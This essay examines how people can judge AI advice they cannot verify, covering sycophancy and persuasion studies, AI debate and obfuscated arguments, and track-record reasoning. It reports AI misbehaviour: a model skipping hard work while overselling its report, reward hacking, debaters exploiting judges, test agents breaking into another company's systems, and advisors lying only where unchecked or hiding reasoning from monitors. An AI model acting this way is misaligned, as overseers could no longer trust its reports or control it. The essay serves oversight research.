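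Wariness may not protect people much. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT sometimes advised for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The advice influenced participants even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence. The study used an early version of ChatGPT, but newer models are hardly less persuasive.

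Political advice can have a similar effect. In 2025 Jillian Fisher and colleagues reported experiments in which participants talked to a liberal, a conservative or a neutral model while forming opinions on political topics and dividing public money among services. Those who talked to a biased model tended to move towards its bias, even when it opposed their own party's views. The budget task is close to the proposed division of labour, since the model only talked to the participants and they made every decision themselves.

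Flattery is a different danger, because the advisor adopts the user's values instead of changing them. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Flattering answers made people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated these answers as better and trusted the model more.

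This makes it easier to fall into the kind of echo chamber Nguyen describes. A racist who wants people to agree with him must find other racists, but a flattering chatbot may agree with him, and with his opponents too.

### Models that argue against their own beliefs

If AI advisors are to argue for rival values, it matters whether they argue as well for positions they don't hold as for those they do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite answers before a judge. Earlier experiments mostly used factual questions with known answers, while this one used moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

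The study began with 300 questions and four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. It put each question to each model five times and treated the model's most common answer as its belief. It then reworded the questions and dropped any that at least one model answered inconsistently, which left 145.

Next they asked each model which side it would like to defend, and described the judge as someone whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might be told that its judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice. The models frequently switched to the side that such a judge would like, and did so much less when they had no description of the judge. An advisor with the same tendency would recommend whatever it expected the minister to favour.

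In the debates, each model spoke three times, in about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner. The researchers told this judge to be objective and gave it no character to play. All four debaters were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, both in debate and in consultancy, where a single AI argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without knowing which side the debater believed, it rated arguments that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

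Carro and colleagues take the debate results as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge's prior beliefs might also explain them. The judge tended to choose the same side of a question whoever argued for it, with agreement of 84.5% when the debaters wrote simultaneously. The researchers suggest that its prior beliefs played a substantial part in this, though they didn't measure those beliefs. If the judge and the debaters often shared beliefs, debaters would win more often when arguing for what they believed because the judge already agreed.

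Even if the advantage is real, it favours the models' beliefs, which may not be right on a question of values. No human judged the debates, and the researchers concede that their measure of beliefs is fairly weak. They couldn't measure whether the judge was correct because the questions had no agreed answers.

When debaters took turns, the second could answer the first and had the last word, and in five of the six pairings it won far more often than chance would explain. A minister who consults rival advisors should therefore have them write at the same time, and should read their advice in both orders.

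### Whether she would approve later

If no outcome can show that value-laden advice was right, the minister's own later judgement might. A year after the decision, with the pressure gone, she could ask herself whether she still approves of it. This test needs no agreed answer or outside expert, and it would reveal choices she made in anger after the bombing. It also leaves her with authority over her own values.

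The test is informative only if she would be less likely to approve of bad advice than of good advice. Suppose she starts out thinking the advice is equally likely to have served her values or not. If she would approve of good advice 90% of the time and of bad advice 40% of the time, her approval should raise her confidence to about 69%. But suppose she has spent the year reading the advisor's reports on how detention is working, in which the advisor dwells on the attack that detention prevented and says little about the innocent people. She might then approve of bad advice 85% of the time, and her approval should raise her confidence only to about 51%. Her approval would add almost nothing to the advisor's own word, just as the disciple's agreement in Goldman's example adds almost nothing to what the guru has already said.

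A person can't tell whether advice has distorted her judgement just by thinking harder. Nguyen's student had reason to trust his academic advisor because his own earlier views came to look naive, but a skilled manipulator could produce the same effect. The people in the flattery experiments also approved of the advice that had made them less willing to repair their relationships.

Teachers, friends and newspapers shape everyone's reflection, and nobody concludes from this that reflection is worthless. But these influences usually disagree, so a person can check one against another. The danger is greatest when the same advisor recommends a choice, reports on its results and helps the person think about whether it was wise.

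She can strengthen the test by writing down, before she reads any advice, how many days of detention she would accept to save a life, and why. If her number has changed a year later, she can look for the argument or experience that changed it, and ask whether she would have accepted it from someone she distrusted. She can also ask the opinion of people who share her general outlook, haven't used the advisor, and have met some of the people the police detained. Such people will be harder to find if her colleagues, her officials and the newspapers all consult the same few chatbots.

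## Inferring trust from a record of checked answers

Someone who can't check a piece of advice, or get an independent opinion on it, can still look at the advisor's record. Suppose a minister has asked an AI advisor 1,000 factual questions about budgets, arrests and the wording of laws, and her officials found every answer correct. She now asks whether her country should join an alliance, and nobody can check the answer before she has to decide. She may reason that because the advisor was right every time anyone checked, it is probably right here too.

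People reason this way about doctors and mechanics, and often do well by it. A good record doesn't verify the next answer, but it may be the best reason most people will ever have for trusting an AI advisor on a strategic question. The reasoning needs four premises:

1. The checked answers are a fair sample of all the advisor's answers.
2. The same skill produces the checked and the unchecked answers.
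3. The advisor has the same motive in both cases.
4. The advisor can't tell which answers people will check.

If the officials had picked the 1,000 answers at random from everything the advisor told her, she could be fairly sure that it is wrong less than 0.3% of the time. An advisor with a higher error rate would get through 1,000 checks without a mistake less than 5% of the time ($0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$). But the officials could only check questions with checkable answers, so their sample contains nothing like the question about the alliance. If such questions make up 2% of what she asks, the advisor could get every one of them wrong and still have a perfect record. So the first premise is false, and the record is evidence about the advisor's answer on the alliance only if the other three premises are true.

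### Whether skill carries over

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about experts, wrote a joint paper on when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions very fast. They agreed that the environment must be regular enough for what the expert notices to predict what happens, and that the expert must have had long practice in it with prompt, clear feedback. Where either condition fails, experience can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

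| Question | Are there reliable patterns? | Is feedback prompt and clear? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the best move in this chess position? | Yes | Yes |
| Will it rain tomorrow? | Yes | Yes |
| Will this share beat the market next month? | Hardly any | Yes |
| Which countries will be at war in ten years? | A few | No |
| Should we join this alliance? | A few | No, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise |

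An AI advisor may become very good at short-range forecasts because developers can train it on thousands of past questions in a day, while human experts get few results to learn from. More training can't make share prices or alliances more predictable, though, and developers have no more feedback on ten-year policies than ministers do.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who was remarkably good at predicting which patients would get typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease. Anyone who judged him by his record would have trusted his predictions.

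They also warn that a professional may be skilled at one part of a job and poor at another without knowing where the boundary lies. An auditor who is excellent with figures, for example, may be much worse at recognising signs of fraud. The minister's AI advisor may have the same problem.

Their conditions concern intuition, but an advisor can also reason in steps, some of which people can check. Advice on an alliance draws on many ordinary skills, such as reading treaties and comparing military budgets. An advisor that failed at these would be useless, so a record of checked answers is a good way to rule out bad advisors. It is weaker evidence that any of the remaining advisors has sound strategic judgement.

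*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) tests on AI models how far trust learned from checked answers extends to new questions. The researchers wanted to train a large model on the answers of a smaller, weaker one, so they needed to know which of those answers were right. Using questions with known answers, they trained a small network to predict whether each of the weak model's answers was correct from the model's internal state as it finished the answer. They then used the network on new questions without showing it the correct answers.

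This worked very well when the new questions were of the same kind. In one test, the network was trained on one set of exam questions and then used to judge answers to others. The weak model got only 43% of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge right. A larger model scored 74% before any further training, 75% after training on a random selection of the weak model's answers, and 81% after training on the answers the network rated most trustworthy. Training on the correct answers also brought it to 81%.

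The network did worse on difficult mathematics problems, where 69% of the answers it rated most trustworthy were right, against 98% for general knowledge. It also did worse when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. Uzunoğlu and colleagues conclude that trust is partly tied to the format of the task. The models were small, and the network was meant to detect mistakes, not deceit. Still, switching from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles is a smaller change than switching from advice on budget figures to advice on an alliance, and chess puzzles at least have right answers.

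### Two advisors with the same record

Suppose the minister thinks there is a 10% chance that her advisor is honest only where people will check, and a 90% chance that it is honest everywhere. To keep the sums simple, assume that an honest answer is always correct. Both kinds of advisor are then certain to produce 1,000 correct checked answers. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she has the selectively honest kind is now

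$$\frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 1} = 0.1.$$

The probability is still 10% after she sees the record, and another 100,000 correct answers would not change it. If both kinds also made innocent mistakes at the same rate, that rate would cancel out of the calculation.

A record can be very strong evidence against other kinds of dishonesty. Suppose the minister's 10% worry had been about an advisor that lies at random in 1% of its answers. The chance that it would pass 1,000 checks is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, so the 10% would fall to about 1 in 200,000. The record is not such strong evidence against an advisor that knows which answers will be checked and lies only in the others.

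She might still be right to follow the advice. In the invented example used earlier, following an advisor was better than relying on her own judgement as long as the chance that it was steering her was below 30%, and she puts that chance at 10%. But 10% was her starting estimate, and the 1,000 answers don't support it. A colleague who started at 50% would still be at 50% after seeing the same answers, and should ignore the advice.

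The same calculation applies to an advisor with no bad motive. It might be *skilled* only on checkable questions, because training corrected its mistakes only on those. Its record would again be perfect, and the minister would again learn nothing from it about the alliance.

In 1985 the economist Joel Sobel modelled how an informant can deliberately build trust in order to exploit it. In his model, a decision-maker repeatedly consults an informant who may be a friend, who wants what she wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The enemy has a reason to tell the truth while the stakes are low, because she will believe him later only if he has been right so far. Suppose he would gain 1 from a lie about a routine matter and 50 from a lie about a war. If he lies about the routine matter, she finds out and he never gets the 50. So he gives her good information for years, and lies when the decision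 is big enough to be worth losing her trust.

In Sobel's model, an enemy who lies loses his influence because the decision-maker soon discovers the lie and stops listening. An advisor that lies about a ten-year policy may never lose its influence. If nobody discovers the lie, its record stays perfect, and it can use the same reputation again on the next question that people can't check.

If the answers can't separate the two kinds of advisor, evidence of how the advisor reached them might. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a selectively honest one might reveal its plan there. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes reading this reasoning as the company's main bet for learning how its models behave outside training. He adds that OpenAI's tests suggest it can rely on the method less and less, because the models are getting better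 at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

### Training on questions with answers

Developers face the minister's problem when they train the advisor. They can't score its advice on alliances, so they train it on something similar that they can score, such as forecasts, and hope the improvement carries over. Bowkis and colleagues call the desired task the "true task" and its substitute the "training proxy". In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

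A model trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests might come to understand what makes models honest. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the model learns to predict bad tests. The developer can find out whether this has happened only by scoring the model's own experiments, and if anyone could do that reliably, there would have been little need to use test prediction as a proxy.

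They see two possible solutions. Researchers could develop a theory of how training generalises (carries over to new tasks) that can predict when a proxy will work. Or they could find a better way to judge the true task, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, and use it to test the proxy.

Others are more optimistic. Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the view that reinforcement learning on a growing range of mostly checkable tasks will carry over to other domains, including those that are hard to supervise. This is plausible because a model that learns to plan, detect its own errors and look for missing information on checkable problems could use the same skills when advising on an alliance. Models have also become good at fuzzy tasks such as writing.

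The paper's reply on writing is convincing. People recognise good prose when they read it, so developers can train models on it directly, using human ratings or the model's criticism of its own drafts. The success of AI writing therefore doesn't show that skill has spread from tasks people can check to tasks they judge badly. Evidence for that would have to come from those harder-to-judge tasks, which nobody can score.

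Pachocki, of OpenAI, is also cautious. He says current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. He says there is no satisfactory theory of generalisation, and doubts that researchers can develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. They would then be relying on systems whose own generalisation is in doubt.

His example of values that carried over only in part is the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored other limits that fit the spirit of their training in other settings. Someone who had checked only for manipulation would have found no violations.

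### Overselling where checks are weak

Users of today's models have seen signs that a model's behavior on checkable work is a poor guide to its behavior on other work. In his April 2026 Redwood Research essay on overselling, Ryan Greenblatt reported seeing such problems mostly on large, difficult tasks and on work that a program couldn't easily check. On very hard-to-check work, mostly conceptual questions and writing, the models often seemed to him to be barely trying. He thought their ability to make work look good was improving faster than their ability to make it good.

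In one case he gave Claude Opus 4.5 a small research project, which included repeating a published experiment, and told it to be thorough. It often skipped large parts without mentioning this in its report. It typically skipped the harder parts, where a program couldn't easily tell whether the work was complete. A user who checked only the finished parts would have found good work and misjudged the whole. Yet when he asks a model directly whether it has followed all the instructions, the answer is usually an immediate no.

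Greenblatt doesn't attribute this to a hidden plan. His guess is that the models picked up these habits through reward hacking on work that was hard to grade. If he is right, an advisor can become selectively reliable without anything like the enemy in Sobel's model. (He also found that AI reviewers were sometimes taken in by other models' write-ups.)

The evidence is thin and comes mostly from one person's use of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. He often ran them unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the limit of what they could do, and he says ordinary use would show the problem much less. Some people told him OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less. Pachocki says OpenAI's newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, though that is a developer's judgement of its own product.

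In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt also estimated a chance of about 70% that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about 45% that they would be almost eliminated. Both estimates are for the kind of work he was doing, which people can check with some effort. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is hardly easier than doing the work, as is generally the case with strategic advice.

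One commenter on the Redwood Research essay, who identified as one of the laboratory employees Greenblatt was arguing against, accepted that models try only superficially at tasks that are hard to evaluate, and said the essay had persuaded them that this was more common than they had thought. But they argued that the behaviour came from simple learned habits rather than strategy. They wrote that a few years ago many people expected models this capable to pursue harmful goals persistently or to undermine their own training, and that these models generally do neither.

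Greenblatt agreed with most of this but didn't find it very reassuring. He thought he would have given only about a 2% chance that models at this level were scheming, so finding no sign of it changed his mind little. Both worried about what comes later, and the commenter didn't think current models were aligned enough to take over alignment research.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, gave a similar account two weeks before the essay appeared, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026). His impression was that models become more aligned on several measures as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

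If the laboratory employee is right, the minister can lower her 10% estimate that the advisor is scheming. That helps with the third premise but does little for the second, because an advisor with no wish to deceive her may still have learned to do careful work on budgets and only to sound careful on alliances. Greenblatt similarly thinks that general methods for getting training to carry over would probably solve most of the problem if models aren't scheming, but would do very little if they are.

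### Records that would tell her more

Official guidance already supports giving AI systems more freedom when they have good records. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, notes that people can't approve every action of an AI agent that takes thousands of them, and that those who try begin to approve without looking. It therefore recommends "graduated autonomy", under which organisations relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Developers should base this on data about the agents' performance.

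The rule is sensible for work whose failures people notice and can reverse. If an agent has filed 10,000 invoices correctly and misfiles the next one, somebody corrects it. The guidance tells organisations to match their supervision to the risk of each action and to whether anyone can undo it, so a good record with invoices shouldn't by itself let the agent move the company's savings. The guidance also states that it doesn't address agents that work exactly as designed and effectively pursue the wrong goals. A record of correct invoices would not reveal such an agent, for the same reason that 1,000 correct answers didn't help the minister.

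She could collect a better record. One improvement is to make the checks blind, so that the advisor doesn't know which answers people will examine. Suppose a selectively honest advisor mistakes a check for an ordinary question with probability $m$, and lies when it does. After $n$ checks without a lie, the minister's 10% becomes

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-m)^n}{0.1\,(1-m)^n + 0.9}.$$

If $m = 0$, this probability stays at 10% however many checks are clean. If the advisor makes the mistake once in 1,000 checks, 1,000 clean checks lower the probability to about 4%. If the advisor makes it once in 100, the same 1,000 clean checks lower the probability to about 1 in 200,000. Even slightly blind checks are therefore far more informative than open ones.

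Blind checks are getting harder to arrange. Bengio and colleagues list among their research priorities tests that work even when a model can tell it is being tested and may hide its abilities or faults. A model may spot questions that examiners make up, since, as Bowkis and colleagues note, models can recognise an author from subtle clues. It would be safer to let the minister ask her real questions and afterwards pick some of the answers at random for close examination.

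A lottery doesn't help with the alliance question, because any capable advisor can see that nobody will be able to check the answer. The minister needs questions that look uncheckable but can be checked. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds for testing AI research agents, and both would suit advisors. The first kind is hard for a layman to judge but easy for a specialist. For example, an expert in fisheries law could examine the advisor's answer to an official who knows nothing about fisheries. The second kind has answers that people found only after the model's training data ended, such as the result of a research project completed last month.

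Answers to hard questions are also better evidence of an advisor's quality than answers to easy ones. Suppose a good advisor gets 99% of easy questions right and a poor one 98%. A hundred correct answers in a row are then only about 2.8 times as likely from the good advisor. On hard questions, suppose the good advisor is right 60% of the time and the poor one 30%. Six correct answers out of ten are then about 6.8 times as likely from the good advisor, so they are stronger evidence despite the four mistakes. The minister's perfect record may only mean that her questions were easy.

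Some questions should also be hard to answer honestly. If the minister plainly hopes that a bridge will come in under budget, and her officials know that it won't, the advisor's answer shows whether the advisor will tell her unwelcome facts. Answers can't show this if there was no reason to distort them, however many there are.

The most relevant questions are those that take years to resolve. They resemble strategic questions more than a question about the number of arrests does, and an advisor willing to lie whenever the truth would come out too late would lie about them too. A government could ask each of its advisors a few hundred such questions a year, store the answers and score them as the results arrive. By then it will be using a newer model, so the scores would show how well the developer's earlier models had done. The government would have to judge whether the developer had trained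 the new model similarly enough for those scores to matter.

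## Judging the argument when the outcome cannot be seen

When a minister can't judge advice well enough from its outcome or the advisor's record, she can still examine the reasons behind it. Similarly, jurors who didn't see the crime can notice that an alibi doesn't fit the train timetable. This assumes that it is easier to spot a flaw in an argument than to reach the right conclusion. If so, someone who couldn't work out whether to join an alliance can still tell a good case for joining from a bad one.

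A person judging AI advice can rely on someone else to find a flaw in the argument, if that party has a reason to tell her and can show her the flaw in a form she can judge. Debate between two AI systems is meant to make this possible. It is one of several methods, known as scalable oversight, that aim to let weaker judges evaluate the work of more capable AI systems.

### Two debaters and one disputed step

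Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In the simplest version, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater that lies will lose to one that explains the lie, so both do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. This applies to debaters that have nothing left to gain by changing strategy, and training may be less stable. Irving and his co-authors mention that a model could learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonest arguments, and start losing to them.

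Debaters can also narrow a dispute until it is small enough for the judge to settle. Suppose an advisor claims a ten-year budget will balance, based on a spreadsheet with a million entries. The first debater splits the total into ten subtotals and states each one. Its opponent picks the one it thinks is wrong, the first debater splits that into ten, and so on. After six rounds they reach a single entry, and the judge looks it up, having read only sixty figures. If the total is wrong, at least one of its ten parts must be wrong, and the same is true at every level below. An honest opponent who knows where the mistake is can therefore always lead her to it.

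Debate also gives the judge evidence about claims such as "this plan contains no hidden danger", which usually have no short proof. If an opponent that would win by naming a danger fails to name one, that is evidence that there isn't one. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the opponent was to find a danger if it existed.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate mainly as a way to train models. They wrote that after training, a user can take the model's answer without holding a debate. A minister who does this is trusting the developer's training. To check the answer herself, she would have to hold the debate and be able to judge it, which she couldn't do if, for example, it turned on a spreadsheet entry and she couldn't read spreadsheets. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the idea that debate helps only judges above some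 minimum level of ability.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

In the budget example, the honest opponent knew where the mistake was. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people, mostly on simple but counterintuitive physics questions. Barnes then described a kind of argument that defeats an opponent who knows there is a mistake but not where it is.

An obfuscated argument breaks a false claim into many parts, only a few of them false, so that neither debater can find out which. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 2,000-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Any number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, so the debater divides the numbers in that span into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The opponent knows that the number isn't prime, because a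 quick test can show this without finding the factors. But to identify the false claim, the opponent would have to find the smaller prime, which is practically impossible, so it can only guess, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

Here the opponent could show the judge the quick test instead, but often it will have nothing that simple to show. A diplomat who has spent a lifetime watching similar treaties fail may be sure that a forty-page case for a treaty is wrong and still be unable to point to the page with the error.

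The judge can't solve the problem by rejecting long arguments that nobody has refuted, because an honest debater could have made the same 1,000 claims if the number had been prime. As Julian Michael and colleagues note in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the original approach let a judge treat one debater's failure to refute the other as reliable proof. Obfuscated arguments make that inference unreliable.

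Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks the question into parts as before. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true instead of having to pick the false one. The prover must then find a part where the estimate is wrong. In the example, the estimator would say that each range has a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. The prover can't improve on this, because it doesn't know where the factor is either. These estimates don't support the prover's conclusion, because 1,000 claims that each have a 0.1% chance of being false will contain one false claim on average.

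Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that under this protocol an honest debater can win with about as much computing effort as a dishonest opponent. The proof assumes stability, which means roughly that the conclusion barely changes when the probabilities of the parts change slightly. An honest prover whose number was prime couldn't win with the 1,000 ranges, because an estimate of 99.9% for each would defeat its argument too, so it would need a more stable one. A survey of 1,000 households is stable in this sense, because a few wrong answers won't change the finding that most of them are in debt. A chain of twenty steps that all have to hold is not stable. If each step is 95% certain instead of fully certain, the chance that the whole chain holds drops to about 36%, provided the steps fail independently.

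Protocols like this also assume that the judge gets the last step right. Bowkis and colleagues observe that existing methods assume one person can give a clear and correct judgement on each small part. Irving co-wrote that paper, so the objection comes from someone within the project.

### What people did with real debates

In two early studies, people debated questions about long texts over one or two turns, but their judges became no more accurate. Michael and colleagues later found that debate worked better than consultancy, which uses a single advisor, when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't.

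In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgments about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half sceptics, and asked them whether claims about it were true. The correct answers to all 121 claims came from scientific articles. In the debates, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for "true" and "false" over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In the consultancies, one copy argued for an answer chosen at random, so it was wrong half the time. The researchers collected 448 sessions of each kind.

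Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage was clear among mainstream judges but not statistically significant among sceptics.

A single advisor had a lot of influence on judges in the consultancy experiments. Judges who started out wrong changed their minds 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer, but judges who started out right also gave up their answer about half the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. After a consultancy, the judges' confidence had a Brier score of 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. After a debate, their score was 0.231, only a little better than 0.25.

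The group that had tested how well models argue against their own beliefs released a larger experiment in October 2026. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covers ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers wrote ten pairs of statements about each development, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements, in three turns of at most 100 words. The 507 human participants were spread over five conditions, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

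Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who judged the same pair of statements before and after reading a debate. With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to be meaningful, although consultancy made people more confident. The gain from debate is real but modest. Going by the percentages, the debate condition had about 92 judges, and 15 more were right afterwards than before. About 42% still chose the false statement, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve.

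Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one question helped people answer a related one. For example, someone who read about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s might then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight. Accuracy on the related question was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, which isn't statistically distinguishable from guessing. They suggest that the benefit transfers, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% for the original question. But the true difference between the two could plausibly be anything from 15 points one way to 13 points the other, so the comparison is weak evidence. Transfer would matter to a minister because a debate that corrects one fact but not the mistaken belief underlying it won't help her with the next decision.

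Judges did best when they voted after the debate and their votes were weighted by confidence, which raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the question gave no further improvement.

Debate helped AI judges much less. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also gave groups of AI judges conflicting beliefs and let them discuss each debate. When all the judges were copies of one model, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one. Groups of different models showed the opposite pattern.

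They attribute the difference between people and machines to debate helping most when it gives the judge information she lacks. The AI judges had probably met the relevant facts in training, and the human judges hadn't. This fits the earlier studies, in which debate worked when one side could quote from a hidden text. A minister can learn facts about a treaty from debaters, but they can't tell her what will happen over the next twenty years.

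Every question in these experiments had a known answer, which made it possible to measure accuracy, and one of the two debaters always defended that answer. On a strategic question, nobody can measure whether a debate improved the minister's decision. The best option may also be one that neither debater is defending, in which case neither gains by mentioning it.

### Debaters that learn to win

The experiments with people used models that had no special training for debate. Developers who use debate as a training method would reward models for winning, so it would matter what kinds of arguments win.

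Some results are encouraging. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained a model by having it debate copies of itself, and its judge's accuracy improved by about 4%. Carro and colleagues report that in 2026 Zachary Kenton and colleagues found the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, compared with the usual method of having another AI system do the grading. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

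Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) studied how debating tactics evolve in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*. They wrote 35 sets of instructions for debaters in seven styles, including rational argument, appeals to authority, emotional appeal and deception. They compared these in tournaments in which two copies of a model argued about a story that the AI judge hadn't seen. After each tournament, they dropped the losing half of each style and had a model write variations on the winners, repeating this for twenty generations.

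In the run described in detail, rational tactics improved fastest and led for most of the time, but deceptive tactics overtook them in the last two generations. Yet tactics that won more often also tended to produce more accurate judges, with a correlation of 0.89 in a run with a small model and ten questions. Judges' accuracy was measured in debates where both sides used the same tactics. Equally skilled debaters may therefore help a judge even when both are trying only to win, at least when one of them can quote the passage that proves it right. Nobody knows whether the correlation would hold after a hundred generations or on a question with no passage to quote.

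### Persuasion without facts to stop it

Clever argument makes little difference when a judge can look up the fact that would settle a dispute, but otherwise she has to go by which argument she finds more convincing. The most serious threat to judging arguments is therefore that AI systems may be able to convince people of almost anything.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked to a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the issues, had been paid to research them and could win cash prizes. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved people's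 ratings by about 8 points more, and the AI systems by about 13 points more.

Forty-three of the debaters practised against the AI system that had beaten them, then came back and still lost. The AI systems normally wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, it lost its advantage and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The number of factual claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, this number strongly predicted how far people's opinions moved.

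Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people who had heard a larger share of inaccurate ones were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

The participants were paid volunteers in a short chat, and a minister with expert officials would be harder to move. The effect had also shrunk from about 13 points to about 2 when the researchers contacted participants again, a median of ten months later. This fading would be little help if the minister signed the treaty the same week she heard the argument.

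Debate should help, because a rival can contest a false claim, and the participants in this study heard only one side. A length limit, which Carro and colleagues used, would also help, but an honest case about deterrence may not fit into 300 words. Without a limit, if the rival also made 37 claims, a judge who couldn't sort the first 37 into true and false would have to sort 74.

A written explanation can mislead people even without a conversation. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 participants 40 questions each, with an AI system's answer and explanation for every question. Ten of the answers were right and thirty wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based it on. In the roughly 65% of cases where they relied on the explanation, average trust was 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones. Wrong answers gained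 the most trust when their explanations looked like an expert's work, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and reasoning that suited the subject.

Participants who relied on their own knowledge were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with average trust ratings of 5.76 and 4.47 respectively. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge protects people. The protection seems narrower than that, because these participants trusted right answers more than other people did but trusted wrong answers almost as much. The researchers had also discarded the least convincing explanations beforehand, and they measured reported trust rather than behavior. People trusted wrong answers more on medium and hard questions than on easy ones, which is a bad sign for strategic advice.

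A debater can also mislead a judge who reaches the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which it is. The debater has plenty of true evidence and chooses the pieces that suggest neglected maintenance. The judge correctly rules that the bridge is unsafe, but she also comes away blaming the maintenance crew, although nobody debated who was at fault.

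Holland and colleagues analyzed debate in a mathematical model, without human judges. In the model, a debater reports a probability at each step of a long argument, and its opponent challenges any report that is too far from the truth. If the debater shifts every report slightly in the same direction, no single report is bad enough to challenge, and the debater wins as often as an honest one would. Over many steps, though, the shifts reveal more and more about the subject the debater wants the judge to think about.

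One proposed defence is to let the opponent challenge a series of reports that are all biased in the same direction. The smallest average bias the opponent can detect shrinks with the square root of the number of reports, so an opponent that can detect an error of ten percentage points in one report could detect an average bias of one point across a hundred. This makes more work for the judge, and it doesn't stop the debater in the bridge example from choosing which true evidence to present.

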